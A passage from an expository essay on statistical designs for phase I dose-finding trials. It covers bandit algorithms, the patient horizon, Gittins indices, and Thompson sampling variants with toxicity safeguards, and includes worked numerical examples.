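where *n* is the number of patients and *H*₂ measures how hard the doses are to tell apart. To find *H*₂, take each dose's distance from the target and subtract the MTD's distance. This is the dose's gap. Put the gaps in order from the smallest, which is the MTD's own gap of zero. Then, for each gap from the second onwards, divide its place in the list by its square. *H*₂ is the largest result. The square is there because halving a gap roughly quadruples the number of patients needed to detect it.

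In the six-dose scenario, the gaps from smallest to largest are 0, 0.15, 0.15, 0.18, 0.20 and 0.25. The third gives the largest value, 3 / 0.15², so *H*₂ is about 133.

To guarantee an error probability of at most *δ*, we set the bound equal to *δ* and solve for *n*:

*n* = 8 *H*₂ log₂(*K*) × ln(9 log₂(*K*) / *δ*).

For 90% confidence, *δ* is 0.1. The first part is 8 × 133.3 × 2.585, or about 2,757, and the logarithm is 5.45, so the trial needs about 15,000 patients. For a trial of 36 patients, the formula gives an upper limit of 23 on the error probability, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. The limit stays above 1 until the trial has about 8,700 patients.

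That number is so large mostly because the proof is loose. Suppose the investigators split the patients equally among the six doses and recommend the one whose observed rate is closest to the target. By a normal approximation, about 75 patients per dose, or 450 in all, would give them 90% confidence. This is a thirtieth of the guaranteed number but still more than ten times the size of a typical phase I trial.

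Newer algorithms remove some of the waste. Sequential Halving needs the size of the trial in advance and bases each decision only on the current phase's patients. *Rate-optimal Design for Anytime Best Arm Identification* (Komiyama, Jang and Honda, 2026) proposes Almost Tracking, which has neither limitation. After each batch of results, it uses all the data so far to set a target share of patients for every arm, then splits the next batch among the arms below their targets. It outperformed Sequential Halving on simulated data and two real datasets.

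With a fixed number of patients, a design that does well for one set of true means may do badly for another, so theorists compare designs by their worst-case performance. By that measure, Sequential Halving is already optimal up to a constant factor. Almost Tracking is designed to find the arm with the largest mean, so investigators would have to adapt it before using it to find the maximum tolerated dose.

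### The objection about toxic doses, and the reply from ordering

Aziz and colleagues don't recommend Sequential Halving for dose finding, mainly because it gives every dose at least about *n* / (*K* log₂ *K*) patients, including doses that are far too toxic. In a trial of 36, two people would get dose 6, which has a one in two chance of causing a serious reaction. In the 15,000-patient trial, more than 800 would get it. They call this highly unethical unless investigators have already ruled out the extreme doses, and they expect other best-arm algorithms to have the same problem. Almost Tracking does, since its guarantee requires every arm to have a minimum share of patients.

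The natural response is to use the ordering of the doses, as the CRM does, but without assuming its curve. *Thresholding Bandit for Dose-ranging* (Garivier, Ménard and Rossi, 2017) studies how to divide patients among doses so that a trial finishes as early as possible in the fixed-confidence setting, where recruitment continues until the error probability is low enough. If toxicity is known to rise with the dose, then as the permitted error shrinks towards zero, the best allocation assigns patients only to the MTD and the doses directly above and below it.

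The reason is that the evidence would favour the dose in between before it favoured a dose two levels away. Suppose dose 4 looks best and we wonder whether the true MTD is dose 6. Because toxicity rises with dose, the toxicity rates would have to be much lower than they appear for dose 6 to be closest to the target, and a smaller difference would make dose 5 closest. Data strong enough to rule out dose 5 therefore also rule out dose 6, without anyone having to take dose 6.

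The saving can be large. In one simulation with six arms and a permitted error of 10%, an algorithm that knew the order needed 483 observations on average, against 3,913 without it. The two arms closest to the target of 1 had means of 1.1 and 1.2, so an algorithm that didn't know the order had to find out which was lower. But in a second simulation the two closest arms had means of 1 and 2, on either side of a target of 1.55, and knowing the order reduced the number of observations only from 3,064 to 2,959. In the six-dose scenario, knowing the order would spare patients doses 1, 2 and 6, but it would not make dose 4 any easier to tell from doses 3 and 5.

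Several things limit this reply at the size of a real trial:

- The neighbours-only result holds for very small error probabilities. Garivier and colleagues doubt that the number of doses stops mattering at moderate ones, and a phase I trial may well be wrong half the time.
- The design has to discover which doses are the neighbours. The algorithm that Garivier and colleagues prove optimal treats any dose with fewer than √*t* − *K*/2 patients, after *t* patients in all, as neglected and gives it the next one. With six doses and 36 patients, that is about three people on every dose, including dose 6.
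- One of the neighbours is above the MTD, so a design that puts learning first will still overdose some people on purpose.

Many clinicians define the MTD as the highest dose with toxicity below the limit, and the overdosing is worse under this definition. Garivier and colleagues find that the best allocation then uses only the MTD and the dose above it, and gives more patients to whichever is nearer the limit. In the plateau example, with a limit of 0.35, the MTD has a toxicity of 0.20 and the dose above it 0.45. Although their formula assumes normally distributed outcomes, applying it here would put 69% of the patients on the dose that is too toxic. That is the fastest way to learn that the dose is over the limit, but it's hard to imagine an ethics committee approving it.

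Knowing the order of the doses also helps designs that aim for low regret. *Threshold-Based Optimal Arm Selection in Monotonic Bandits* (Varude, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) proves that when the goal is the arm closest to a target, the lower limit on long-run regret depends on a single neighbour of the best arm. If the MTD's toxicity is at or above the target, every higher dose must be further away, so only the dose below could be a better choice. If the MTD's toxicity is below the target, only the dose above could be. The paper tests its algorithms by simulation and does not prove that they reach this limit. The limit also describes very long trials. In the six-dose scenario, the formula would put about 59 people on dose 3, which is impossible in a trial of 36.

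The FDA's approach avoids the worst of the objection in a more practical way. Investigators first escalate cautiously, then randomise only among doses that looked tolerable, so nobody gets a dose as toxic as dose 6 just to rule it out. But the comparison can find the right dose only if that dose is included. The 3+3 rule stops at a dose with half the target toxicity almost one time in five, and if investigators then randomise between that dose and a lower one, they will never try the dose they were looking for.

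## Count participants and future patients on one scale

O'Quigley gives priority to the next patient in the trial, while best-arm algorithms aim only at a good recommendation for patients who come after it. Berry and others who take the decision-theoretic view give each participant and each future patient equal weight, so the right amount of exploration depends on how many people are still to be treated.

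Berry compares coronary artery disease, which kills about 380,000 people a year in the United States, with Tay-Sachs disease, a fatal inherited disorder that affects fewer than 50 newborns a year there. For coronary disease, he accepts that randomising hundreds or thousands of patients may come close to the best design, because so many others will benefit from the answer. For Tay-Sachs disease, he thinks randomising would be unethical and that doctors should instead give a promising new therapy to every available patient until the death rate shows that it is no better than standard care.

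### The patient horizon

The statisticians Anscombe and Colton independently put this idea into a formula in 1963. Both started from the patient horizon, *N*, which includes the trial's own participants. Anscombe set out his version in a review of a book on sequential trials, as Jobjörnsson and Christensen recount in *Anscombe's Model for Sequential Clinical Trials Revisited* (2017). Colton analysed the simpler version in *A Model for Selecting One of Two Medical Treatments* (1963).

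Suppose investigators compare two doses with similar side effects. They give each dose to *n* patients, and everyone else then gets the dose that did better. Let *d* be the true difference between the success rates. The *n* participants on the worse dose each lose *d*, on average. The other *N* − 2*n* people lose *d* each only if the trial picked the wrong winner. The expected loss is therefore

*d* × [*n* + (*N* − 2*n*) × P(wrong winner)].

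A larger trial increases the first term and reduces the second. To see where the balance falls, take true success rates of 0.5 and 0.3. The difference between the observed rates is then roughly normal, with mean 0.2 and variance (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7)/*n*, or 0.46/*n*. The wrong dose wins if this difference comes out negative, which has a probability of Φ(−0.295√*n*), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Trying each value of *n* gives these results:

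| Patient horizon *N* | Best *n* per dose | Share of all patients in the trial | Chance of picking the wrong dose | Expected people on the worse dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 21 | 21% | 8.8% | 35 |
| 1,000 | 48 | 9.6% | 2.1% | 67 |
| 10,000 | 94 | 1.9% | 0.2% | 115 |

With 10,000 patients, going from 21 to 22 participants per dose puts one more participant on the worse dose and spares about 50 later patients from it. Going from 94 to 95 spares slightly less than one, so the investigators should stop at 94. When the horizon grows fifty-fold, the best trial size grows only four or five-fold, because the chance of a wrong choice falls very quickly as *n* rises.

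There is something circular about this calculation, since investigators who knew that the rates were 0.5 and 0.3 would not need a trial. Colton's answer was to average over a prior distribution for the difference. If the prior is normal with mean zero and standard deviation *s*, and each patient's outcome has variance *v*, the best number per treatment is

*n* = *N* / (3 + √(9 + 4*R*)), where *R* = *Ns*² / (2*v*).

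With *s* = 0.2 and *v* = 0.23, which roughly match the example, the best *n* is 17 for a horizon of 200 and 161 for a horizon of 10,000. The trial for the longer horizon is larger than in the table because the true difference may now be small, and even a small difference is worth finding with 10,000 patients.

Colton also showed that the best trial never includes more than a third of patients. When the difference between treatments is tiny, the advantage of choosing by trial rather than by coin toss is proportional to √*n*, and the *N* − 2*n* patients outside the trial benefit from it. The gain is then proportional to (*N* − 2*n*)√*n*, which is largest when *n* is a sixth of *N*, so that a third of patients are in the trial. The best trial is smaller when the difference is larger.

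### Stopping as soon as the evidence is good enough

Colton also considered a trial that treats patients in pairs, one on each treatment, and stops when one treatment's lead reaches a set margin. He measured the gain relative to splitting everybody evenly between the treatments. The best trial of this kind gained 25% more than the best fixed-size trial when *R* was close to zero, and 11.5% more when *R* was about 58.

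Anscombe proposed a stopping rule that depends on the horizon, *N*. If the investigators start with no strong opinion, they stop after *n* pairs once the probability that the trailing treatment is better has fallen to *n*/*N*. After 50 pairs, the threshold is 25% if the horizon is 200 but 0.5% if it is 10,000. By this reasoning, no single level of statistical significance suits every disease.

Chernoff and Petkau (1979), in *Sequential Medical Trials Involving Paired Data*, worked out the exact optimal rule for the same problem. In the cases they tabulated, the expected loss under Anscombe's rule was at most about 6% higher. If doctors keep splitting patients evenly, the loss grows in proportion to the horizon *N*. With the best fixed-size trial it grows like √*N*, and with the optimal sequential trial only like (log *N*)². Raising the horizon from 200 to 10,000 multiplies *N* by 50, √*N*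 by about 7 and (log *N*)² by about 3.

### Working back from the last patient

These trials still assign equal numbers to both treatments until they stop. A bandit design can change the allocation after every patient, and for small problems backward induction finds the best possible design. We assume that each outcome is available before the next patient arrives, as Berry does in *The Application of Two-Armed Bandit Strategies to Clinical Trials*, an early report from the University of Minnesota.

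The method starts with the last patient. Nobody will use what that patient's result teaches, so the best choice is whichever treatment then has the higher expected success rate. The statistician records this choice for every set of results the trial could have produced by then. Next comes the patient before. If a treatment has expected success rate *m*, then the expected number of successes from choosing it is

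*m* × (1 + *V₁*) + (1 − *m*) × *V₀*,

where *V₁* and *V₀* are the expected numbers of later successes after a success and after a failure. The statistician already has both values from the previous step, picks the treatment with the larger total, and continues back to the first patient.

Berry illustrates the result with four patients and two treatments. At the start, every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely for each treatment, so after *s* successes and *f* failures the expected rate is (*s* + 1)/(*s* + *f* + 2). Patient 1 gets treatment 1. If it succeeds, its expected rate rises to 2/3, and patient 2 should get it too. If it fails, its expected rate falls to 1/3, and patient 2 should get treatment 2, whose expected rate is still 1/2.

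The interesting case is a success followed by a failure on treatment 1. Its expected rate is back to 1/2, the same as for treatment 2, which nobody has tried. The choice makes no difference to patient 3, but it does to patient 4:

- If patient 3 gets treatment 2, a success raises its rate to 2/3 and patient 4 gets it. After a failure, patient 4 gets treatment 1 at 1/2. Patient 4's average chance of success is 7/12, or 0.583.
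- If patient 3 gets treatment 1, a success raises its rate only to 3/5, because it already has two results. After a failure, patient 4 gets treatment 2 at 1/2. The average chance is 11/20, or 0.55.

Patient 3 should therefore get the untried treatment. This doesn't lower patient 3's chance of success, but with slightly different numbers it would. Suppose two patients are left and doctors know treatment 1 works 55% of the time. Giving it to both produces 1.10 successes on average. Trying treatment 2 on the first patient, and giving it to the second only if it works, produces 1.108, but lowers the first patient's chance from 55% to 50%.

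Berry gives the average success rate for his four patients as 5/9, or 0.556, but that is the figure for three patients. For four, the chances of success under the optimal strategy are 1/2, 7/12, 7/12 and 11/18, which average 0.569. Any allocation that ignores the results gives 0.5. With 100 patients the optimal average is 0.649, and as the number grows it approaches 2/3, the average success rate of the better treatment. Most of the improvement comes from dropping treatments that fail. With four patients, choosing the wrong treatment for patient 3 when the two treatments are tied would reduce the expected number of successes in the whole trial by less than 0.01.

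The calculation grows quickly with the number of patients, and the storage it needs grows with the cube of that number. Efficient programs can now handle two-treatment trials of several thousand patients, according to Villar and Jacko, but each added treatment makes the problem much larger.

### The Gittins index

The mathematician John Gittins found in the 1970s that a slightly different version of the problem can be split into smaller problems. In this version, patients keep arriving indefinitely, and each counts less than the one before by a fixed discount factor, such as 0.9. A factor of 0.9 is equivalent to counting everyone equally when there is a 10% chance, after each patient, that no more will come, which gives about 10 patients on average. A factor of 0.99 gives about 100.

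Under these conditions the statistician can give each treatment a score, the Gittins index, which depends only on that treatment's own results. Always choosing the treatment with the highest index is optimal. The index is the success rate at which a treatment whose rate is known would be an equally good choice. For an untried treatment with every success rate equally likely, and a discount factor of 0.9, it is about 0.70. A doctor should therefore try this treatment in preference to one known to work 65% of the time, even though the untried treatment's expected rate is 50%. Trying it once, and staying with it only if it succeeds, breaks even against a known rate of about 0.64, and better strategies break even against higher rates.

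With a fixed discount, the doctor explores as if the end of the trial were always equally far away, but exploration should decrease as the last patient approaches. The loss is small. Villar and Jacko report simulated 148-patient trials with success rates of 0.3 and 0.5, in which a Gittins design with a discount factor of 0.99 averaged 70.2 successes, compared with an exact optimum of 70.7.

A more serious limitation for dose finding is that the result requires unrelated arms, so the index for one dose does not use outcomes at neighboring doses.

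### One objective for a phase I trial

To use the link between doses, Bartroff and Lai (2010), in *Approximate Dynamic Programming and Its Applications to the Design of Phase I Cancer Trials*, kept a dose-toxicity curve, the two-parameter logistic model, and changed the objective. They chose the doses to minimise

the expected sum of each participant's loss + the loss from the final estimate of the MTD.

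A participant's loss is the distance between the dose and the true MTD, with an overdose counting three times as much as an equal underdose. This loss underlies EWOC at the 25th percentile. The loss from the final estimate is its squared error.

Exact backward induction is infeasible here because the state of the trial is an entire probability distribution over curves. Bartroff and Lai used an approximation called a rollout. For each dose the next patient might get, the computer simulates the rest of the trial many times, giving all later patients the EWOC dose. It then chooses the dose with the lowest average total loss. One simulated trial of 24 patients took 49 minutes on a desktop computer. They also built a hybrid that takes 0.4 seconds and moves the dose about a tenth of the way from the EWOC dose towards the one that would give the most information about the curve.

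They tested the designs on a colon cancer trial of the drug 5-fluorouracil, with a target toxicity of one in three and 24 patients:

| Design | Total loss | Typical error of the final estimate | Patients dosed above the MTD | Patients with serious reactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.81 | 0.126 | 29% | 28% |
| Hybrid | 0.92 | 0.128 | 23% | 25% |
| EWOC | 1.13 | 0.138 | 20% | 26% |
| CRM | 1.65 | 0.118 | 63% | 36% |
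| Learning only | 1.71 | 0.126 | 12% | 23% |
| 3+3 with ten doses | 1.87 | 0.138 | 1% | 17% |

The rollout reduced the total loss by about 30% compared with EWOC and also gave a better final estimate of the MTD. It gave more patients a dose above the MTD, but kept doses closer to the MTD overall. The learning-only design, which chooses doses only to learn the slope of the curve, estimated the MTD no better than the rollout and treated its participants much worse.

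However, this objective gives later patients little weight. The squared error of the rollout's final estimate is 0.126², or 0.016, which is 2% of the total loss of 0.81. Nearly all of the saving therefore comes from better doses for the 24 participants, whose early results help in treating those who join later. To count everyone equally, as Anscombe and Colton did, we would replace the last term with one patient's loss multiplied by the number of later patients. With thousands of later patients, that term would dominate and the best design would explore more.

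A year later, Bartroff and Lai (2011), in *Incorporating Individual and Collective Ethics into Phase I Cancer Trial Designs*, proposed a simpler design in which the investigators explicitly set the weight, *λ*, on future patients. Each dose minimises the next patient's expected loss plus *λ* times the expected loss of the patient after that. The second patient represents everyone who follows, so *λ* can be greater than 1. In simulated 24-patient trials, raising *λ* from 1 to 4 cut the typical error of the final estimate from 67 to 59 mg/m² and the participants' total loss from 470 to 455, compared with a total loss of 986 for the CRM.

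Because it explored, the design also moved the dose the wrong way after about one patient in seven, going up after a serious reaction or down after none. The CRM never did this. A doctor would find it hard to explain to a patient why the dose has gone up just after the previous patient had a serious reaction.

### Rare diseases, where the participants are most of the patients

If most people with a disease are in the trial, the horizon is little larger than the trial. In *A Bayesian adaptive design for clinical trials in rare diseases*, Williamson, Jacko and colleagues (2016) started from the backward-induction design, which suits this case because it maximises successes among the participants. They simulated trials of 75 patients with two treatments, one with a success rate of 0.5 and the other with a rate that they varied from 0.1 to 0.9.

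The optimal design put the most patients on the better treatment, but its power, the chance that a statistical test detects the difference, stayed below 30% in every scenario, even for large differences. It also underestimated the worse treatment's success rate. When the true success rates were 0.5 and 0.2, the average estimates were 0.49 and 0.12. If a treatment does badly at first through bad luck, the design drops it, so no later results correct the low estimate.

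Williamson and colleagues changed the optimal design in two ways. Each patient has a 0.9 probability of getting the treatment the optimal design would assign and a 0.1 probability of getting the other. The calculation also heavily penalises ending the trial with fewer than 15% of the patients on either treatment. The revised design had only slightly less power than equal randomisation, and the estimate for the worse treatment rose from 0.12 to 0.19. It put up to 35 percentage points more of the patients on the better treatment than equal randomisation did, and at most about 10 points fewer than the optimal design did.

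These changes are hard to justify in strict decision-theoretic terms. If no patients come after the trial, power has no value, and the changes only reduce the number of successes. They make sense if other doctors or regulators need convincing, but then there are later patients, and the calculation should include them. The penalty also pushes much of the allocation to the worse treatment toward the end of the trial, when the design is filling its quota and the evidence against that treatment is strongest.

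### Guessing the horizon and choosing the weights

Nobody knows the horizon exactly. Colton suggested multiplying the number of new cases a year by the years until a better treatment is likely to be ready for testing. For Tay-Sachs disease in the United States, a ten-year wait would give fewer than 500 patients. Berry would use a probability distribution for *N* instead of a single number. This is easy in the two-dose formula, where the loss is linear in *N* and only the average number of later patients matters. The average can include the chance that the drug fails. If there will be 10,000 patients but only one chance in ten that the drug is approved, the best trial in the earlier example has 49 patients per dose instead of 94.

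A moderate mistake about the number of patients does little harm, but a large one can do a lot. If investigators plan for 5,000 patients when there are really 10,000, they would choose 80 per dose, and only about six more people would get the worse dose than if they had planned correctly. If they plan for 200, about 785 more would get it. If they plan for 10,000 when there are only 200, the trial takes in 188 of the 200 and puts 94 people on the worse dose instead of 35. Upton and Lee (1976), in *Importance of Patient Horizon in Sequential-Analysis of Binomial Clinical-Trials*, compared two ways of allocating patients and found that the difference between them was small compared with the effect of misjudging the horizon.

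The weights are harder to settle than the horizon because more data won't resolve a disagreement about them. In Bartroff and Lai's comparison, EWOC beat the CRM when an overdose counted three times as much as an equal underdose, but the CRM beat EWOC when the two counted the same. The rollout did best under either weighting when they built it on the matching loss. The formula also leaves out people who are ill during the trial but not enrolled in it. Jobjörnsson and Christensen extend Anscombe's model to include them, assuming that they get the current standard treatment until the trial ends.

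Counting everyone equally also lets investigators do things to participants that a doctor could not do to a patient. With a horizon of 10,000, Anscombe's rule continues the trial after 50 pairs even if there is only a 2% chance that the trailing treatment is better. One person in the next pair then gets a treatment that is almost certainly worse, which O'Quigley's standard forbids.

Critics have often complained that Anscombe's model neglects ethics, and Jobjörnsson and Christensen list two modifications made in response. One adds an explicit ethical cost to the loss, and the other makes the trial stop before it reaches a fixed fraction of the horizon. In the two-dose example with 10,000 patients, a limit of 1% would mean 50 participants per dose instead of 94. That would spare 44 participants the worse dose, but about 163 more people would get that dose after the trial. Someone who counts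 every patient equally would reject the limit, while someone who thinks investigators owe more to the people they enrol might accept it.

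## Keep some exploration, within safety limits

The formulas of Anscombe and Colton require an estimate of the patient horizon, and the best designs built on that reasoning require heavy computation. Investigators commonly avoid both by giving most patients the dose that looks best and sometimes giving a rival dose, more often when the rival is more plausible. They also exclude doses that look too dangerous. The best-known version of this compromise adapts the rule that Thompson proposed for two treatments in 1933.

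### One draw of Thompson sampling

In a search for the MTD, Thompson sampling gives the next patient each dose with a probability equal to the current chance that it is the MTD. Aziz and colleagues begin with the simplest version, which treats the doses as unrelated. At the start, every toxicity probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely for each dose. After *s* reactions among *m* patients on a dose, the posterior distribution of its toxicity is a Beta distribution with parameters *s* + 1 and *m* − *s* + 1, which has a mean of (*s* + 1)/(*m* + 2). For each new patient, the investigators:

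1. draw one random number from each dose's posterior distribution;
2. give the patient the dose whose number is closest to the target;
3. update that dose's distribution with the result.

A dose wins the draw exactly as often as it is likely to be the MTD, so nobody has to calculate that likelihood.

Suppose the target is 0.30, and four patients have taken each of doses 3, 4 and 5.

| | Dose 3 | Dose 4 | Dose 5 |
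|---|---|---|---|
| Serious reactions | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Posterior distribution | Beta(1, 5) | Beta(2, 4) | Beta(3, 3) |
| Posterior mean | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| One draw | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Distance of the draw from 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Chance of being the MTD | 28% | 46% | 26% |

A greedy design would choose dose 4, because its mean is closest to the target. In this draw, dose 3 comes out best, so the next patient gets it. Another draw might lead to dose 4 or 5.

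Based on the last row, the next patient has a 46% chance of getting the true MTD under the greedy rule. Under Thompson sampling, the chance is 0.28² + 0.46² + 0.26², or about 36%. In return for this lower chance, later patients benefit from what the investigators learn about doses 3 and 5, which a greedy design might never try again.

The investigators should not use a random draw to choose the final recommended dose. If they did so in this trial, they would recommend dose 3 or dose 5 more than half the time, even though dose 4 fits the data best. A random draw is useful for allocating the next patient because the investigators learn from the result, but they learn nothing from randomizing the final recommendation. Aziz and colleagues chose Thompson sampling partly because its main competitor, the optimistic approach used by many bandit algorithms, does not suit an MTD trial. Optimistic algorithms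 work out the highest payoff each arm could plausibly have and play the arm with the highest one. An MTD trial has no such payoff to compare, since several doses might plausibly sit exactly on the target. Thompson sampling needs only a definition of the best dose.

The rule also explores the same amount whether the result will be used to treat 50 future patients or 50,000. Someone who shares Berry's view would consider this a fault.

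### What Theorems 1 and 2 guarantee

Aziz and colleagues prove that in a long trial this simple version puts few patients on inferior doses. The theorem uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which for two probabilities *x* and *y* is

kl(*x*, *y*) = *x* ln(*x*/*y*) + (1 − *x*) ln((1 − *x*)/(1 − *y*)).

This is the average weight of evidence that one patient provides against a toxicity of *y* when the true toxicity is *x*. It is zero when *x* and *y* are equal and grows as they move apart.

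Theorem 1 says that, on average, the number of patients who get an inferior dose *k* is at most about

ln(*n*) / kl(*p_k*, *d_k*),

plus a constant that does not depend on the size of the trial, *n*. Here *d_k* is the toxicity that would make dose *k* exactly as good as the MTD. There are two such values, one on each side of the target, and *d_k* is the one closer to *p_k*. If the target is 0.30 and the MTD has toxicity 0.27, a dose with toxicity 0.33 would be just as good. For a dose with toxicity 0.45, *d_k* is therefore 0.33.

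By Theorem 2, no uniformly efficient design can do better as *n* grows. A design is uniformly efficient if, whatever the true toxicities are, the number of patients on each inferior dose grows more slowly than any power of *n*. This condition excludes designs that do well only by luck, such as giving everyone dose 4, which is perfect if dose 4 happens to be the MTD.

Together, the theorems say that Thompson sampling explores about as little as a design can if it is to work for every set of toxicities. But they describe very large trials. In the six-dose scenario with a target of 0.30, where dose 4 is the MTD, the leading terms for 36 patients are:

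| Dose | Toxicity | kl(*p_k*, 0.30) | ln(36) / kl |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.201 | 18 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.091 | 39 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.061 | 59 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.050 | 72 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.087 | 41 |

For dose 5, kl is 0.45 × ln(0.45/0.30) + 0.55 × ln(0.55/0.70), which is about 0.0498. Since ln 36 is 3.58, the leading term is about 72 patients, twice the size of the trial. After 72 patients on dose 5, the results would typically be about 36 times as likely under its true toxicity as under a toxicity of 0.30. A trial of 36 patients cannot collect that much evidence against even one dose, let alone five.

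The five terms add up to 229 patients on inferior doses. The trial needs about 380 patients before this sum is smaller than the trial itself, and about 860 before the formula puts half of them on the MTD. The formula also adds a constant, which Aziz and colleagues warn can be large. They describe the theorem as a "sanity-check" that justifies trying more realistic versions of the rule.

Theorem 2 also doesn't strictly cover this scenario, because it assumes that the MTD's toxicity differs from the target. The proof relies on the amount of evidence a design needs to rule out that an inferior dose is really better than the MTD, but no dose can be better than an MTD that is exactly on target. Changing dose 4's toxicity to 0.29 or 0.31 makes the theorem apply, and the leading term for dose 5 then rises to 83.

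### Drawing a whole curve

The simple version ignores the order of the doses, and in simulated trials of 36 patients it often did little better than choosing a dose at random. Versions meant for real use draw an entire dose-toxicity curve instead of a separate number for each dose.

Aziz and colleagues use the two-parameter logistic model described earlier. The numbers *x_k* that stand for the doses come from physicians' prior guesses of each dose's probability of toxicity. With guesses of 0.06, 0.12, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50, these numbers run from −2.75 for dose 1 to 0 for dose 6. The prior for *a* allows only positive values, so toxicity always rises with the dose. For each new group of patients, a computer draws one pair (*a*, *b*) from the posterior distribution, and the investigators give the dose that is the MTD on the curve defined by that pair.

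For instance, a draw of *a* = 1.2 and *b* = 0.3 gives toxicities of 0.20, 0.33 and 0.45 for doses 3, 4 and 5, so the group gets dose 4. A draw of *a* = 0.5 and *b* = −1 gives a flat curve that reaches only 0.27 at dose 6, so the group gets dose 6.

This second draw shows the danger of sampling while the data are sparse. The posterior then includes many flat curves, and drawing any of them assigns a patient to the top dose. In simulated trials of the six-dose scenario, plain Thompson sampling gave about a fifth of the patients dose 6, the most toxic one. Aziz and colleagues propose two ways to limit this.

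The first, TS(*ε*), keeps the draw close to the greedy choice. The investigators make a Thompson draw and accept it only if the estimated toxicity of the drawn dose is within *ε* of that of the dose the CRM would give. Otherwise they draw again, up to 50 times, and if every draw fails they take the least toxic of the 50. With *ε* = 0 this is the CRM, and with *ε* = 1 it is plain Thompson sampling.

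Aziz and colleagues tried margins of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.1, found similar results and reported those for 0.05. With this narrow margin, TS(0.05) explores only while the estimated toxicity curve is flat enough to put neighbouring doses within 0.05 of each other. For example, if the estimated toxicities of doses 3, 4 and 5 are 0.18, 0.27 and 0.38 and the target is 0.30, the CRM gives dose 4. No other dose is within 0.05 of its toxicity, so TS(0.05) gives dose 4 too.

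The second, TS_A, allows draws only from an admissible set of doses. To be in the set, a dose must meet two conditions:

- Patients have already taken it, or it is the lowest dose that nobody has taken.
- The posterior probability that it is more toxic than the MTD is no higher than a cut-off, which Aziz and colleagues set at 0.8.

The investigators then rescale the probabilities of the admissible doses so that they add up to 1. Here is an example in which patients have taken doses 1 to 4:

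| | Dose 1 | Dose 2 | Dose 3 | Dose 4 | Dose 5 | Dose 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being the MTD | 2% | 8% | 25% | 35% | 15% | 15% |
| Chance of being above the MTD | 0% | 2% | 10% | 35% | 70% | 85% |
| Chance that the next group gets it | 2% | 9% | 29% | 41% | 18% | 0% |

Dose 6 fails both conditions. Dose 5 passes, so the next group has an 18% chance of getting a dose that is probably above the MTD. EWOC at the 25th percentile limits the chance of exceeding the MTD to about one in four, so it would not give dose 5 here. Aziz and colleagues found that TS_A performed worse when the cut-off was too small. A strict limit on overdosing also prevents investigators from learning whether the higher dose is acceptable.

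Like the CRM, both versions use the average curve to recommend a dose. The simulations began with a start-up phase in which groups of three received the lowest dose, then the next, until someone had a serious reaction. The model-based draws began only after that.

### Looking for an efficacy plateau

Some of the drugs that first prompted this work reached a plateau in effectiveness well below the MTD. Riviere, Yuan and colleagues (2016), in *Phase I/II dose-finding design for molecularly targeted agent*, cite PTK/ZK, which blocks blood vessel growth and whose effect barely changes above 1,000 mg. They developed their design for a trial of propranolol in angiosarcoma, a rare cancer of the blood vessels, because doctors expected the drug's effect to plateau.

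In their model, the chance of a response rises with the dose up to a plateau point, *τ*, and then stays constant. The investigators start by treating every dose as equally likely to be *τ* unless laboratory data suggest otherwise. In earlier work on drug combinations, most of the same statisticians used a greedy rule that always took the most probable value of *τ*. This worked reasonably well with about three doses of the targeted drug, but with six or more it often got stuck. For example, if early results suggest that the plateau begins at dose 3, everyone gets dose 3, and nobody learns that dose 4 works better, even if it does.

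Riviere and colleagues describe a dilemma about timing. If investigators become greedy too early, they are more likely to recommend the wrong dose, and if they become greedy too late, many patients get wrong doses on the way. Their design, MTA-RA, makes exploration fade on a schedule. The investigators list the doses whose probability of being *τ* is within

0.2 × (1 − *I*/*N*)

of the highest, where *I* is the number of patients so far and *N* here is the planned size of the trial. They choose one of the listed doses at random, in proportion to its probability, and treat it as the plateau point. They then estimate the response rates and give the dose with the highest estimate, taking the lowest dose if several tie.

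Suppose that in a trial of 60 patients, dose 3 has a 35% probability of being the plateau point, dose 4 has 28% and no other dose has more than 15%. After 15 patients, the margin is 15 percentage points, so doses 3 and 4 are both on the list, with chances of 56% and 44%. If the probabilities were the same after 45 patients, the margin would be 5 points and only dose 3 would remain.

MTA-RA also has an admissible set, and a dose must meet three conditions to be in it. As in TS_A, patients must have already taken the dose, or it must be the next one up. The probability that its toxicity exceeds the limit of 0.35 must be below 90%. Once more than three patients have taken it, the probability that its response rate exceeds 20% must be at least 40%. If no dose qualifies, the trial stops.

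The toxicity condition is loose. If we judged a dose on its own from a uniform prior, it would stay in the set even after two of its first three patients had serious reactions, with an 87% probability that its toxicity exceeds 0.35.

The plateau version of Thompson sampling extends the randomness to the whole model by drawing a toxicity curve and an efficacy curve with a plateau point for each group. The investigators then give the lowest dose that reaches the highest drawn efficacy among doses whose drawn toxicity is within the limit. The TS_A variant uses MTA-RA's three conditions. Exploration under Thompson sampling has no schedule, so it fades only as evidence accumulates, and a trial with ambiguous results keeps exploring up to its last patient. Exploring with the last patient might improve the final recommendation but doesn't benefit that patient.

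Both designs have to deal with tumour responses that take longer to appear than toxic reactions. In the simulations by Riviere and colleagues, a patient arrives every three or four weeks and each response takes up to seven weeks to assess. The investigators therefore count a patient who has not yet responded as a partial result, and give it more weight the longer the patient has been followed. Otherwise, they would have to halt recruitment or ignore their most recent patients.

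### SEEDA: optimism inside a set of allowed doses

Once investigators measure efficacy, they can be optimistic about a dose's benefit. *Learning for Dose Allocation in Adaptive Clinical Trials with Safety Constraints* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) uses this optimism in a design called SEEDA, which aims to maximize responses among the participants while keeping their average toxicity below the limit *θ* with a probability of at least 1 − *δ*.

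SEEDA uses the CRM's kind of toxicity curve, with one unknown parameter *a* that all the doses share, and makes no assumption about efficacy. After trying each dose once, the investigators repeat three steps:

1. They estimate *a* from the toxicity results at all the doses.
2. They form the admissible set, which contains every dose whose toxicity would be at most *θ* if *a* were higher than the estimate by a margin that shrinks as the trial goes on.
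3. Within the set, they give the dose with the highest value of observed response rate + √(*c* ln *t* / *N_k*), where *t* is the number of patients so far, *N_k* is the number on that dose and *c* is a constant of about 2.

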